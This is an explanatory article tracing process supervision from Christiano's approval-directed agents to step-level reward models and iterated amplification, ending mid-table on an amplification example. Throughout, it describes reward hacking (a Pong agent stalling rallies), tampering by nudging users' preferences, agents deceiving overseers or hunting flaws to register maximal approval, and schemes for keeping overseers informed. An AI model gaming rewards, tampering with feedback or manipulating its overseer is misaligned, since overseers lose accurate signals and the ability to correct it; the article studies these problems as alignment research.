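# How process supervision developed, from approval-directed agents to step-level reward models

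## Rewarding actions and rewarding results

Process supervision trains an AI system on judgements of the individual steps it takes. Outcome supervision, the more common alternative, trains the system on a judgement of the result. For example, a teacher supervises the process when marking every line of a pupil's working, and the outcome when checking only the final answer. Process supervision began as a safety idea, with a 2014 proposal for "approval-directed" agents, and after 2022 researchers took it up as a way to train models that score each line of a written solution. Both versions use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score.

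### Policies, returns and credit

The learning program is the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each moment the agent takes an action, and the environment (or a person, or another program) sends back a number, the reward. Almost anything can count as an action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook (2018), mentions the voltage on a robot's motor and the decision whether to have lunch. The agent's policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation, and training changes those probabilities. One complete run, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze, is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode. The aim of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

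Designers often count later rewards for less than early ones. They do this with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the return after an action becomes

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward that follows the action at once, r₂ the one after that, and so on. Suppose an agent takes four actions and receives rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. With γ = 1, each of the four actions has a return of 1. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With γ = 0 they are 0, 0, 0 and 1, because each action then counts only for the reward directly after it.

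Sutton and Barto call an agent with γ = 0 "myopic". This is usually a handicap. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent that earns its reward by reaching an object. If only the immediate reward counts, nothing in training favours setting out towards the object. Some later safety proposals still use myopic agents deliberately, which is workable because somebody supplies a reward for every action.

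Sutton and Barto's textbook advises using rewards to specify "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A chess program should be rewarded for winning, and not for capturing pieces or holding the centre, since it might otherwise learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Process supervision breaks this rule. The argument for it is that an overseer, the person or system whose judgement supplies the training signal, need not give a fixed reward for every captured piece, because a good player will object to a capture that loses the game. But this requires an overseer who plays chess well, whereas anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, a DeepMind paper by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), makes the same point about computer chips. Engineers can optimise a chip's layout against its measured area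 and power consumption, but judging each design decision takes detailed expert knowledge.

Rewarding results has its own drawback, the credit-assignment problem of working out which actions in a long series deserve credit or blame for the outcome. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, give the example of working out which moves won a game of Go. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to a 1961 paper by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and explain that late, sparse feedback makes a good decision hard to tell from a lucky one.

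Longer episodes make it harder to tell which actions deserve credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a language model's solution to a hard competition mathematics problem can exceed 30,000 tokens (the word fragments such models read and write), and that agents in one software-engineering setup averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Several common training algorithms still give every token in an episode the same credit, so when an episode fails, they penalize a wrong command at the third turn no more than each correct command after it. When every attempt at a problem fails, algorithms that score each attempt against the group's average learn nothing from any of them. *InT* (2026) proposes a way to learn from such failed attempts.

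### Reward models

For many tasks, nobody can specify the reward in advance. Most people can recognise a good backflip or a properly cleaned table, but a programmer would struggle to write a formula for either. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead trained a second neural network, a reward model, to predict the reward from human judgements. Others had tried the idea on smaller problems, and the 2017 paper applied it to the large neural networks of the day.

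Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted in a simulated world, and a standard algorithm adjusted its policy to raise the reward predicted by the reward model. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers fitted the reward model to those choices.

The fitting works like this. The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip, and the numbers add up to a score for the clip, S₁ for one and S₂ for the other. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

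e^S₁ / (e^S₁ + e^S₂)

If two clips have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. If one clip's score is higher by 1, the predicted chance that a person will prefer it is about 73%, much as a lead in Elo points gives a chess player's chance of winning. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the choices people made. The trained model scores every moment in a clip, even though people judged whole clips.

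The method needed little human effort. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari video games were more mixed. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

Another advantage, according to Leike and colleagues, is that the user only has to evaluate outcomes, while the learning algorithm works out which actions deserve credit. Used this way, reward modelling leans towards rewarding results, but the same kind of network can also learn from judgements of single steps. The later split between outcome reward models and process reward models is a disagreement about which judgements to train the network on.

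### Written steps and two kinds of supervision

A language model continues a text one token at a time, and it can write an answer without first writing any working. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that large models do much better if they first write a chain of thought, "a series of intermediate reasoning steps". With just eight worked examples in front of each question, Google's PaLM 540B set a record on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.

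A chain of thought divides an answer into steps, and each step fits the definition of an action. Uesato and colleagues treat the language model as the policy, the problem and the steps so far as its observation, and the next step as the action. The size of an action is a choice, and Zhang lists single tokens, longer segments and whole turns of a conversation as options. A written line is a practical unit because a person can read it and say whether it is good, which they can't do for a fragment of a word. However, Uesato and colleagues warn that the written line may differ from the computation inside the network, which a judge of the text does not evaluate.

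Outcome-based supervision trains a system on a judgement of the final result only, while process-based supervision trains it on judgements of the individual steps or actions, whatever result follows. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay from Ought, a research organisation that builds AI tools for reasoning, places the two at opposite ends of a spectrum. One of its examples is a system that advises on business decisions. At the outcome end, designers train the system towards decisions that look good in hindsight, judged by the money they made. At the process end, they train it to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who has had time and tools to examine them. A system in between might use a forecast of long-term results to choose among several decisions that look equally good in advance.

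The spectrum covers any sequence of actions, in mathematics or elsewhere. Uesato and colleagues point out that a person who rates a step may be judging either the step itself or what it led to. Rating single steps therefore does not by itself make supervision process-based.

### Two errors that cancel

An invented example shows how far the signals can differ. A school buys 5 boxes of 12 pens, keeps 20 pens for the office and shares the rest equally among 8 pupils. How many pens does each pupil get? The right answer is 5, since 60 − 20 = 40 and 40 ÷ 8 = 5. A model writes the four steps in the table below. A multiplication error in the first step makes the total ten pens too low, but the third step adds ten pens without justification, so the errors cancel and the final answer is correct.

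| Step | Final-answer check | Label: is everything so far correct? | Overseer: was this a sensible thing to do? (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 5 boxes of 12 make 50 pens | no signal | incorrect | 3 |
| 2. 50 − 20 = 30 pens are left | no signal | incorrect | 8 |
| 3. 30 does not divide by 8, so round up to 40 | no signal | incorrect | 0 |
| 4. 40 ÷ 8 = 5 pens each | correct | incorrect | 5 |

The final answer, 5, is correct, so the solution gets a reward of 1. Without discounting, all four steps have a return of 1, and training makes all four more likely, including the one with the invented pens. Over thousands of problems this partly corrects itself, because rounding up for convenience seldom leads to the right answer, but some bad steps can survive. Uesato and colleagues show a solution from a model trained only on final answers, for a problem about a man who changes his face mask twice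 on each of three daily outings. The model correctly concludes that he uses 12 masks in two days, but its reasoning includes the statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

The correctness labels in the table follow the rule that Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators, who marked the first major mistake in each solution. Every step before the mistake counts as correct, and the mistake and everything after it count as incorrect. Here the first step is wrong, so all four are labeled incorrect. These labels show exactly where the first mistake is, but they don't distinguish the harmless subtraction from the invented pens. If annotators checked each line on its own, the labels would be wrong, right, wrong, right, so two sets of step labels can differ on half the lines of the same solution.

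The overseer instead rates each step without knowing how the solution ends. Multiplying gets a 3 because it was the right move but the product is wrong. Subtracting the office's pens gets an 8 because a careful person would do that next. Rounding up gets a 0 because a remainder in a problem about sharing pens is a reason to go back and check. The last step gets a 5 because it applies the right operation to an unreliable number. Under myopic training, the reward for each step depends only on that step's rating, so the correct final answer doesn't increase the reward for the third step. The ratings are a matter of judgement, and another overseer would give different ones. This is a weakness of the method, because the training signal is only as good as the overseer.

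### Reward hacking and tampering

The two errors cancelled by luck. A learning algorithm can also find such routes and reinforce them, because it favours whatever scores well. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed it among five practical research problems. Christiano and colleagues ran into it when they trained a reward model for the video game Pong only on comparisons from the start of training. The model had captured only part of what matters in the game, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced extremely long, repetitive rallies.

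Tampering is reward hacking that works by changing the feedback mechanism itself. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant that talks to the same users repeatedly and is trained to maximise those users' total satisfaction. It could raise its score by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Leike and colleagues treat tampering separately because the remedy may differ. A more accurate reward model would have helped the Pong agent, but it does little against an agent that can alter the model, its inputs or the people who train it.

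Process-based feedback partly solves this problem. If users rate each of the assistant's actions, and each action earns only its own rating, then an action that later changes their preferences gets no credit for that change. The assistant might still nudge users, but training would not select for it. Uesato and colleagues argue that rewarding outcomes while penalising tampering works only for tampering people can detect. Their argument does not rule out an agent learning steps that merely look good to the overseer.

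Interest in process supervision came from a concern for safety and a concern for accuracy. Researchers worried that a system trained on results would reach them by means its designers would reject, and they hoped that marking each step would produce more correct answers. In mathematics, improving one mostly improves the other, because bad steps seldom lead to right answers, but this no longer holds wherever manipulation earns a high rating.

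## Approval-directed agents

Process supervision goes back to a 2014 blog post by Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on reward models. He later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, according to Filan (2021). The post became known as *Approval directed agents*, but *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) cites it by its original title, "Model-free decisions".

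Around 2015, Christiano restated the proposal more formally in *Abstract approval-direction*. *Concrete approval-directed agents*, from about the same time, describes a version that a programmer could train. In *Iterated Amplification*, a collection of his writing on alignment, Christiano (2018) placed the original 2014 post first in the part on basic intuitions.

Christiano asked whether a useful machine needs a goal at all. In *Recent AI safety work*, his note announcing the posts, he described their subject as "useful agents without goals". Most people thinking about AI safety at the time assumed that advanced machines would pursue goals, and asked how to choose goals that people could live with.

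### The decision rule

For every action open to it, an approval-directed agent estimates the rating its overseer would give that action after considering it at length. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. As a formula,

a* = argmaxₐ E[V(a)]

where V(a) is the rating the overseer would give action a on reflection, E is the average over everything the agent is unsure about (including the overseer's opinion), and argmaxₐ picks out the action for which that average is highest. A goal-directed agent follows a similar-looking rule,

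a* = argmaxₐ E[U(outcome of a)]

where U is a utility function, a number for how good each outcome is.

The second formula could also include the overseer, if U measured how much the overseer would like the outcome. The agent would then search for any action that leads to an outcome the overseer likes, including actions the overseer would not have thought of or would have refused to allow. In the first formula, the overseer rates the action itself, so consequences count only as far as the overseer foresees them. *MONA* (2025) builds on this feature and relies on the overseer's approval for foresight. Since each action is judged only by its own rating, the agent can be myopic in Sutton and Barto's sense, with γ = 0. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) accordingly describes approval as a single-step reward signal.

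The rule is also meant to remove the agent's motive to manipulate its overseer. Following a 2018 post by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, Steven Byrnes (2026) explains in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* that an agent that maximises the output of a human evaluation has a reason to deceive the human, because a deceived human gives high marks. An approval-directed agent instead judges its plans by the overseer's present standards, and a person who has not been brainwashed will usually give a low rating to a plan for brainwashing them. The argument depends on the overseer's standards being applied before the plan can influence them. Oesterheld reports, citing a comment by Christiano, that Christiano considered it crucial for the overseer to look only at the action and not at its consequences.

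A reader of *Recent AI safety work* asked whether such an agent would differ from an uploaded copy of its overseer. Christiano replied that the agent simulates a person no more than a goal-directed agent simulates the universe. Both make predictions, which can be good or bad, so a programmer can build a crude approval-directed agent now and a better one later. He added that the overseer can use the agent's help when deciding what to approve of, while an upload of the unaided overseer would not have that help.

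The rule had a predecessor in machine learning. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) let people train a program by watching it play and giving positive or negative feedback on its moves. The program fitted a model to the feedback and then, in each situation, chose the move that the model predicted would earn the most reward from the trainer. It ignored later rewards because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer's feedback already accounted for a move's long-term effects.

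Knox and Stone tested the method on Tetris with nine trainers, four of whom had no background in computer science. By the third game, the human-trained program was clearing about 66 lines a game, while the self-taught programs they compared it with were clearing five or none. Some of the self-taught programs went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games, but the human-trained one had already reached its peak. Knox and Stone attributed this low peak mainly to their simple linear model and the way they updated it, so the peak is poor evidence about the limits of human judgement.

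TAMER's inventors wanted people with no programming skill to be able to teach an agent quickly, which is useful when, say, every practice run wears out a robot. They did not offer it as protection against an agent that might work against its trainer. Christiano's rule also differs in using the rating an overseer *would* give after long thought, rather than the button presses that TAMER's trainers made during play.

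### The weaker of agent and overseer

An approval-directed agent takes only actions that look good both to it and to its overseer. *Approval directed agents* concludes that the agent's decisions can be no better than those of the less capable of the two. An approval-directed chess program, for example, plays the moves its overseer would think good, which may not be the best ones. If the overseer is a club player who would reject a queen sacrifice that wins twelve moves later, the program will not play it, even if it has calculated the win.

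Christiano accepted this cap because he thought it would be higher than it first appears. The overseer's deliberation is hypothetical, so one person can oversee many agents. For the same reason, the deliberation can last much longer than any real decision would justify, and the overseer can be imagined to have powerful computers and a staff of assistants. Christiano also listed hindsight among the overseer's resources, which is hard to reconcile with his insistence that the overseer look only at the action.

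He also argues that the actions being rated can be small. The overseer of a chess program could rate its choices about which lines of play to examine next, and the final move would follow from those choices. A club player who cannot see that a sacrifice wins may still agree that a forcing line deserves another look, and will certainly recognise a checkmate at the end of it. If the program makes billions of these choices a second, and each one matches what the overseer would have approved after careful thought, the program can play much better than the overseer. Rating the lines of a written solution applies the same idea to mathematics.

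The cap can also rise over time, because an agent can advise its overseer or oversee a stronger successor. Christiano later developed this idea as iterated amplification.

How much this helps depends on how well an agent can predict ratings that nobody has given. Byrnes points out that one person considers several plans a second in everyday life, so no staff of human judges could keep up with a machine doing years of intellectual work. A learned substitute has to stand in for the overseer, and its judgements may differ from the real person's. Byrnes also thinks the cap seriously constrains invention. A system designing futuristic nanotechnology might consider a plan in terms its overseer has never heard of, and an accurate imitation of the overseer could rate that plan no better than the overseer could.

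### What Christiano hoped to gain

Christiano argues that goal-directed designs lock in decisions early. An agent with the wrong goal may never correct it, and *Approval directed agents* adds less obvious commitments that an agent might be unable to repair, such as a bad attitude towards infinite quantities or bad priors (its beliefs before seeing any evidence). In an unforeseen situation, an approval-directed agent does whatever its overseer would most approve of, so its designers need not decide beforehand what it should do. It can change its own reasoning, and even its overseer, if the present overseer approves. *Abstract approval-direction* adds, for example, that designers need not represent human values as a single number or decide in advance how to model the agent as part of the world it acts on.

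Oesterheld examined the claim that designers can also avoid choosing a decision theory, meaning a rule for how to choose rationally. In Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and has left it empty if it expected you to take both. Under evidential decision theory, you should take only the closed box, because people who do so usually end up rich. Under causal decision theory, you should take both, because your choice cannot change what is already inside. With an approval-directed agent, the overseer can use one theory to score actions while the agent uses the other to search for a high score.

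Oesterheld proved that the agent's choices follow the overseer's decision theory when the score depends only on the action, and the agent's own decision theory when the overseer sees how much money the agent made before scoring it. Christiano's claim therefore holds for an overseer who rates actions before seeing their results. Oesterheld notes that such ratings are less accurate and that the agent may learn more slowly.

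Christiano's second argument is that approval-direction fails mildly. Suppose the designers specify the overseer slightly wrongly, so that the agent predicts the ratings of an apathetic person who only glances at each proposal. The agent will then do lacklustre work, and people will notice and fix the mistake. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the error, because correcting it would get in the way of the goal. If an approval-directed agent turns out to be cleverer than anyone expected, the extra intelligence mostly goes to waste.

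This argument is convincing for lazy overseers but less so for those who can be fooled, as *Abstract approval-direction* acknowledges. A system that learns from real ratings has an incentive to find actions whose descriptions alone distort the reader's judgement. Christiano observes that this incentive applies only when the system shows an action to a human, not when it carries one out. Even so, he reports that some safety researchers considered the problem a deal-breaker.

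The same post presents approval-direction as a simple route to corrigibility, the willingness of a system to accept correction from its users. If users firmly tell an agent to switch off, but it calculates that it could serve them better by continuing to run, it will still switch off if the overseer would rate that more highly. It also would not take its user's brain apart to learn the user's preferences more exactly, since it does not need great intelligence to predict that the user would object. Christiano admitted that this does not explain how a machine should reason about its own possible errors, and that the design leaves that problem to the overseer.

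His third argument is that an overseer who judges actions can start out knowing much less than one who judges outcomes. Christiano thought the most credible proposals for giving a powerful agent its goals used what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "indirect normativity", which means describing how to find out what is good instead of describing the good directly. But an overseer who judges outcomes must in principle be able to judge the entire future of the universe, including societies as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. Christiano wrote that people might first have to become radically wiser and settle every outstanding question about what they value. If the overseer judges actions, designers can begin with a simple agent and a simple overseer and strengthen both together, provided that each overseer approves of the next and can recognise an improvement.

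*Abstract approval-direction* illustrates the difference with two boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. Suppose the agent's evidence gives a 70% chance that the diamond is in A. An overseer who has the same evidence, and thinks about it for at least as long, will also prefer A, and the agent will choose A. Now suppose the overseer has seen inside the boxes and would rate the right choice 1 and the wrong one 0. The agent cannot see inside, so it expects a rating of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. It still chooses A, so the overseer's extra knowledge doesn't change the decision. Christiano concludes that an overseer needs to know everything the agent knows, but doesn't need to know more.

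That is far easier than judging the future of the universe, but it is still hard. If an agent has read every medical journal, its overseer must have the benefit of that reading too. Christiano recognised this, and said that one of the key questions for the field was whether AI assistants could keep people that well informed.

### A bridge that may collapse

In the diamond example, the worst outcome for the agent was an empty box. When one mistake is much worse than another, how the overseer gives ratings matters a great deal, and *Approval directed agents* shows why with an example about driving across a bridge.

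The agent estimates a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and believes the overseer knows for certain whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has a 99% chance of being the best action, so its expected rating is 0.99. Staying off the bridge is best only if the bridge would collapse, so its expected rating is 0.01. The agent therefore drives across, taking a 1% risk of disaster to avoid a small delay.

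Christiano suggests two fixes. The overseer can give the 1 to whichever action is best given what the agent knows, so driving across earns a good rating only if the agent knows that the bridge is safe. Alternatively, the overseer can grade actions by how good or bad their outcomes are. Christiano gives no figures for the second fix, so suppose that the overseer deducts a full point for a collapse and a thousandth of a point for a detour.

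| How the overseer rates | Driving, if the bridge is sound / unsound | Detour, if the bridge is sound / unsound | Expected rating of driving | Expected rating of detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the best action in fact, 0 for the other | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 for the best action given the agent's knowledge | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Graded by outcome | 1 / 0 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

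The agent takes the detour under either repair. With graded ratings, it does so whenever a collapse is more than 100 times as bad as the delay, since the chance of collapse is one in a hundred. All-or-nothing ratings cannot express how much worse a collapse is than a delay, because they treat a needless detour and a fatal drive as equally wrong.

The problem arises because the overseer knows more than the agent. An overseer who also put the risk at 1% would have judged the detour best and given it the rating of 1. The overseer's extra knowledge did no harm in the diamond example, but here it leads to a reckless choice unless the overseer uses it carefully. Christiano thought the overseer should probably apply both fixes, and noted that this is easier if the overseer understands what the agent is thinking and which possibilities it is considering. He also recommended that, when the stakes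 are high, the overseer should sometimes give the best rating to stopping and asking the real person, even if the agent already knows the answer. The agent will then also ask when it only thinks it knows.

### From a rule to a program

Christiano did not know what an advanced AI system would look like, so he treated it as a black box and asked how to build an approval-directed agent around it. He considered three cases, from easiest to hardest.

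In the easiest case, the component answers questions in ordinary language and can assign a probability to any sentence. For each possible action, the program queries it for the rating from 0 to 1 that the overseer would give if they understood the situation and had a few hours to think. The program then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Changing the name in the question changes the overseer. A present-day language model can answer such a question, but its answer may not match the considered view of the person named.

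Christiano called the component in his second case a "math intuition module". It assigns probabilities only to perfectly precise statements, such as the claim that an algorithm gives a particular output for a particular input. The designers would therefore have to define the overseer's considered approval mathematically. Christiano had sketched such definitions and was hesitant about them, but he found it promising that any progress was possible in such an extreme case. He expected real systems to fall between his two cases, sharing some human concepts and lacking others.

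In the hardest case, the only tool available is a learner that predicts the label of a new example from labelled ones. At each time step T, the agent predicts a number, approval_T(a), for every available action a and takes the action with the highest prediction. It then records its sensor readings. At any time, the overseer can rate any action at any step, including past steps, and the agent updates its predictions.

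Christiano compared this agent with AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent, which would manipulate its overseer if that raised its reward. He argued that the approval-directed learner would not try to do this, because it only predicts how the overseer will rate its present options. Later in the essay, however, he described how this protection could fail. Someone else might take over the keyboard and enter false ratings, and the agent might begin to act on those ratings as soon as it expected them. In the worst case, this change in behaviour would be what gave the intruder access, so the agent's predictions would have led to tampering. Christiano would not have used the method where the stakes were high. He later added a note to the essay saying that systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network, most resemble this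 third case.

*Concrete approval-directed agents* works out a trainable version. It uses two learning algorithms, A and B, and a human operator:

1. A proposes an action. In 99% of cases the system simply carries it out.
2. In the remaining 1%, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B does not, the system carries out the action and B gets a payoff of 0.
3. If B does challenge, the operator examines the proposal, with the help of as many additional approval-directed agents as she wants. B gets an opportunity to challenge every action these helpers propose.
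4. The operator gives A a payoff of +1 or −1 for the quality of the proposal, and B a payoff of +1 or −1 for whether the challenge was appropriate. The system then drops the proposal and asks A for a new action.

The operator reviews fewer than one in a hundred of the agent's proposed actions. Only the actions she scores enter the labelled training data, so the agent learns to choose as if she would review every proposal. The agent never carries out the proposals she scores, so she has to judge them on their merits, without seeing the results.

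Christiano set a demanding standard for success. An approval-directed agent should be able to do any task that engineers can otherwise automate, at not much greater cost and in a way the operator is happy with. Safety researchers often call the extra cost of a safer method its alignment tax. Christiano thought the scheme could meet the standard only if AI systems were nearly as good at explaining their choices as at making them, and if the operator and her assistants could tell good explanations from bad ones. A would also have to be unable to learn proposals that are useless but immune to criticism.

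It was uncertain whether the scheme would work. Christiano pointed out that it is much easier to train a program to fly a drone by rewarding good flying than to build one that can explain why a motor command was right. He expected an agent built under the scheme to perform below the state of the art in most domains. An earlier version included a "watchdog", a slightly less intelligent program that filtered everything A and B sent to the operator. Christiano dropped it after realising that its limited intelligence was no guarantee, since A and B might implicitly communicate with it.

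### Christiano's worries

*Approval directed agents* ends with three main concerns. Christiano wondered whether an approval-directed agent could be as useful as a goal-directed one without an extremely powerful overseer, and whether designers could define approval by examples, without first sharing a vocabulary with the machine. He was cautiously optimistic about both. He thought the most important concern was whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour arising inside it.

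Christiano also considered two smaller problems. An overseer who reflects for a thousand years might stop caring about the real world, or decide that they are living in a simulation, and their ratings would change accordingly. He therefore preferred to define approval as what the overseer would say after a few hours at a desk under normal conditions. The designers might also accidentally specify the wrong overseer, and that overseer might approve of actions that keep the designers from discovering the mistake. He thought this unlikely, since a botched description of one person will seldom happen to describe another person of similar intelligence.

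The worry about inner goals is that an approval-directed agent could develop one through the way it chooses actions. To act well, it has to predict the overseer's ratings, which involves deciding which calculations to run and which memories to consult. It might make those decisions in order to predict accurately, and it would then have an internal goal even though it doesn't choose its outward actions to pursue one.

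Christiano replied that the internal decisions can be approval-directed as well. The agent would run a calculation because the overseer would rate running it highly. If the overseer's judgements are coherent, he argued, a series of individually approved steps adds up to behaviour the overseer approves of, just as steps that each maximise some quantity together maximise it. He thought this might even work better than maximising approval directly. If the overseer would mistakenly rate a harmful action highly, a system that searches for high ratings may find that action and take it. A system whose search also needs approval would not set out to find such mistakes, because the overseer would disapprove of the search. *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes an agent hunting for unknown security flaws that would let it register maximal approval. If the overseer could see and rate that line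 of thought, training would discourage it.

The process has to stop somewhere, because asking whether the overseer would approve of moving a number in memory itself requires moving numbers. Christiano replied that goal-directed programs face the same difficulty. At the lowest level, both kinds of program follow their next instruction or a simple rule of thumb, and what matters is the standard somebody used to choose those instructions and rules. He gave the example of a function he had written that used a mediocre rule of thumb to choose between two methods at each stage of a calculation. He could instead have labelled some cases with the method to use and trained a model to predict his choice, letting it ask him when it was unsure.

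The reply works for a system whose parts a person can inspect and label. It is weaker for a system found by searching over whole agents, where the designers see only behaviour. *Approval directed agents* acknowledges that such a search gives no control over the agent's inner workings. An agent that earned high approval in tests might not seek approval elsewhere, much as humans do not reliably maximise the number of their descendants even though evolution selected them for reproducing. Christiano first concluded that such a search probably could not produce approval-directed agents, but he later added a note saying that powerful black-box search or gradient descent probably could.

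*Abstract approval-direction* is also less strict about inner goals. Christiano allows that each internal decision might simply aim at a high rating for the system's final action. He argues that errors in this inner reasoning would rarely do lasting damage within a single action, because the overseer would rate a bad action badly. The argument therefore depends again on the overseer's ability to recognise a bad action.

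Byrnes, who rejects the algorithms Christiano later proposed for building such agents, thinks people provide some evidence that the underlying motivation is possible. Someone who takes pride in being honest usually admires another person who values honesty. They want that person's approval but do not want to get it by trickery, because they imagine the person's reaction before deceiving them, and the person they imagine is appalled by the plan. Byrnes does not yet know how to reproduce this in a machine, or whether doing so would solve the problem of an overseer who cannot understand the plan.

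## Iterated amplification and the search for a capable overseer

An approval-directed agent can act only as well as its overseer can judge, and many tasks are too hard for anyone to judge well. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call these tasks "beyond human scale". Their examples include setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. An overseer could wait for results, but an economy takes years to respond to a policy, so training would be very slow. A quicker measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, rewards an agent for manipulating its users.

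Christiano's answer was to let the machine help its own overseer. He developed the idea between 2014 and 2018, working at OpenAI in the later part of that period. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary he endorsed, he wanted people to be able to build assistants that, however powerful, only try to help their operators and can still compete with less safe machines.

### Bootstrapping and HCH

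Christiano called the first version, from December 2014, bootstrapping. An overseer who thinks for a long time can judge an agent slightly cleverer than they are. With that agent as an adviser, they can judge one slightly cleverer still, and so on, until the available technology, rather than the overseer, limits how capable the agent can be.

An action's rating is whatever the overseer would say about it after consulting the agent. Giving advice is also an action, so the same definition applies to the agent's advice, which the overseer could rate after consulting the agent again, and so on. The overseer rates only a random sample of real actions, and a model learns to predict the ratings, so nobody has to carry out the endless series of consultations. The agent's advice may be worthless at first, but it improves as ratings accumulate, and the ratings improve with it.

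In 2016, Christiano described an idealised version, in which a machine answers questions exactly as you would if you had the machine. When you use it, you consult a copy of yourself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. He named this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Nobody can build it, because it requires an infinite tree of perfect imitations. Christiano wanted a precise definition of what a person would conclude after ideal reflection, and HCH was the best he had, though he saw plenty of problems with it.

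Another of Christiano's examples from 2016 shows how a weak adviser can help. Suppose the adviser cannot say whether table salt or sugar dissolves better in water, but knows how to measure solubility and that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. A person who asks for those facts one at a time can work out that sugar is about six times as soluble. Christiano called this step amplification, because the person and the adviser together answer a question that the adviser could not answer alone. Under some simple assumptions, repeating the step leads towards something very like HCH.

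### What the overseer has to know

An overseer can be cleverer than an agent and still misjudge its work. If an agent submits a story copied from an obscure novel, a far better-read overseer who doesn't know that novel may praise the story as original. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states the problem formally. A strong agent B wants a weaker agent A to pursue B's utility function U, and rates each output y of A with an estimate B(y) of U(y). If the estimate is "efficient" relative to A, meaning that A cannot predict its errors, A does best by doing what B wants. If A can predict an error, it can exploit that error to earn a higher rating.

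Informed oversight is the problem of making sure the overseer has the information the agent has. Taylor et al. (2016) listed it among eight research topics and asked how to train a system to act in ways that help its overseer assess it accurately. Christiano preferred to let the overseer see the agent's internal workings, for instance by training a second network that shares the agent's weights (its learned numerical settings) and explains the agent's actions.

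The overseer would need to understand only the facts the agent relies on, not everything about the agent. Christiano's simple example was linear regression. Fitting a line to data by computer is much easier than designing the line by hand, but the fitted line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks.

He gave the example of a machine that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics nobody can follow. Without informed oversight, people must either approve the design without knowing whether it is sound, or reject it and lose the benefit of everything the machine understands better than they do.

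### Training on a team's answers

The 2018 paper turns amplification into a training algorithm. The algorithm uses a human expert, H, and a neural network, X, which begins by answering at random. The composite system Amplify^H(X) consists of H and several copies of X. To answer a question Q, H asks X a subquestion Q₁ and gets an answer A₁, then asks another, up to a fixed number k. H then combines X's answers into a final answer A.

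Four processes run in parallel:

1. The system draws a question, and H answers it with X's help. The system stores the full transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
2. A second network, H′, trains on these transcripts to predict H's decisions, meaning which subquestions H asks and what final answer H gives.
3. The system draws more questions and answers them with H′ in H's place. It keeps only each question and its final answer, (Q, A).
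4. X trains on these pairs by ordinary supervised learning, so that it learns to produce A directly from Q.

H′ exists to save H's time. It only has to learn how to divide questions and combine answers, which should take much less data than learning to solve whole problems. It has to keep learning throughout training because X's answers are nonsense at first and only gradually begin to make sense.

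Many questions come with a long context, such as a hundred-page design document. X processes the whole context, while H and H′ see only the parts they ask about. An expert can therefore help answer a question about a document too long for them to read.

One of the paper's tasks, shown here with invented numbers, illustrates how X improves. The context is a rule σ that moves the numbers 1 to 8 through the cycle 1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 6 → 3 → 8 → 5 → 1. The question is where 1 ends up after five applications of σ, written σ⁵(1), and the answer is 3. H can look up single applications, and splits the five into two, two more and one.

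| Round | Question | What H does | Answer X trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ²(1) | Looks up σ(1) = 4 and σ(4) = 7 | 7 |
| 1 | σ⁵(1) | Asks X for σ²(1), gets a random guess and builds on it | Probably wrong |
| 2 | σ⁵(1) | Asks X for σ²(1) and gets 7, asks X for σ²(7) and gets 6, then looks up σ(6) = 3 | 3 |

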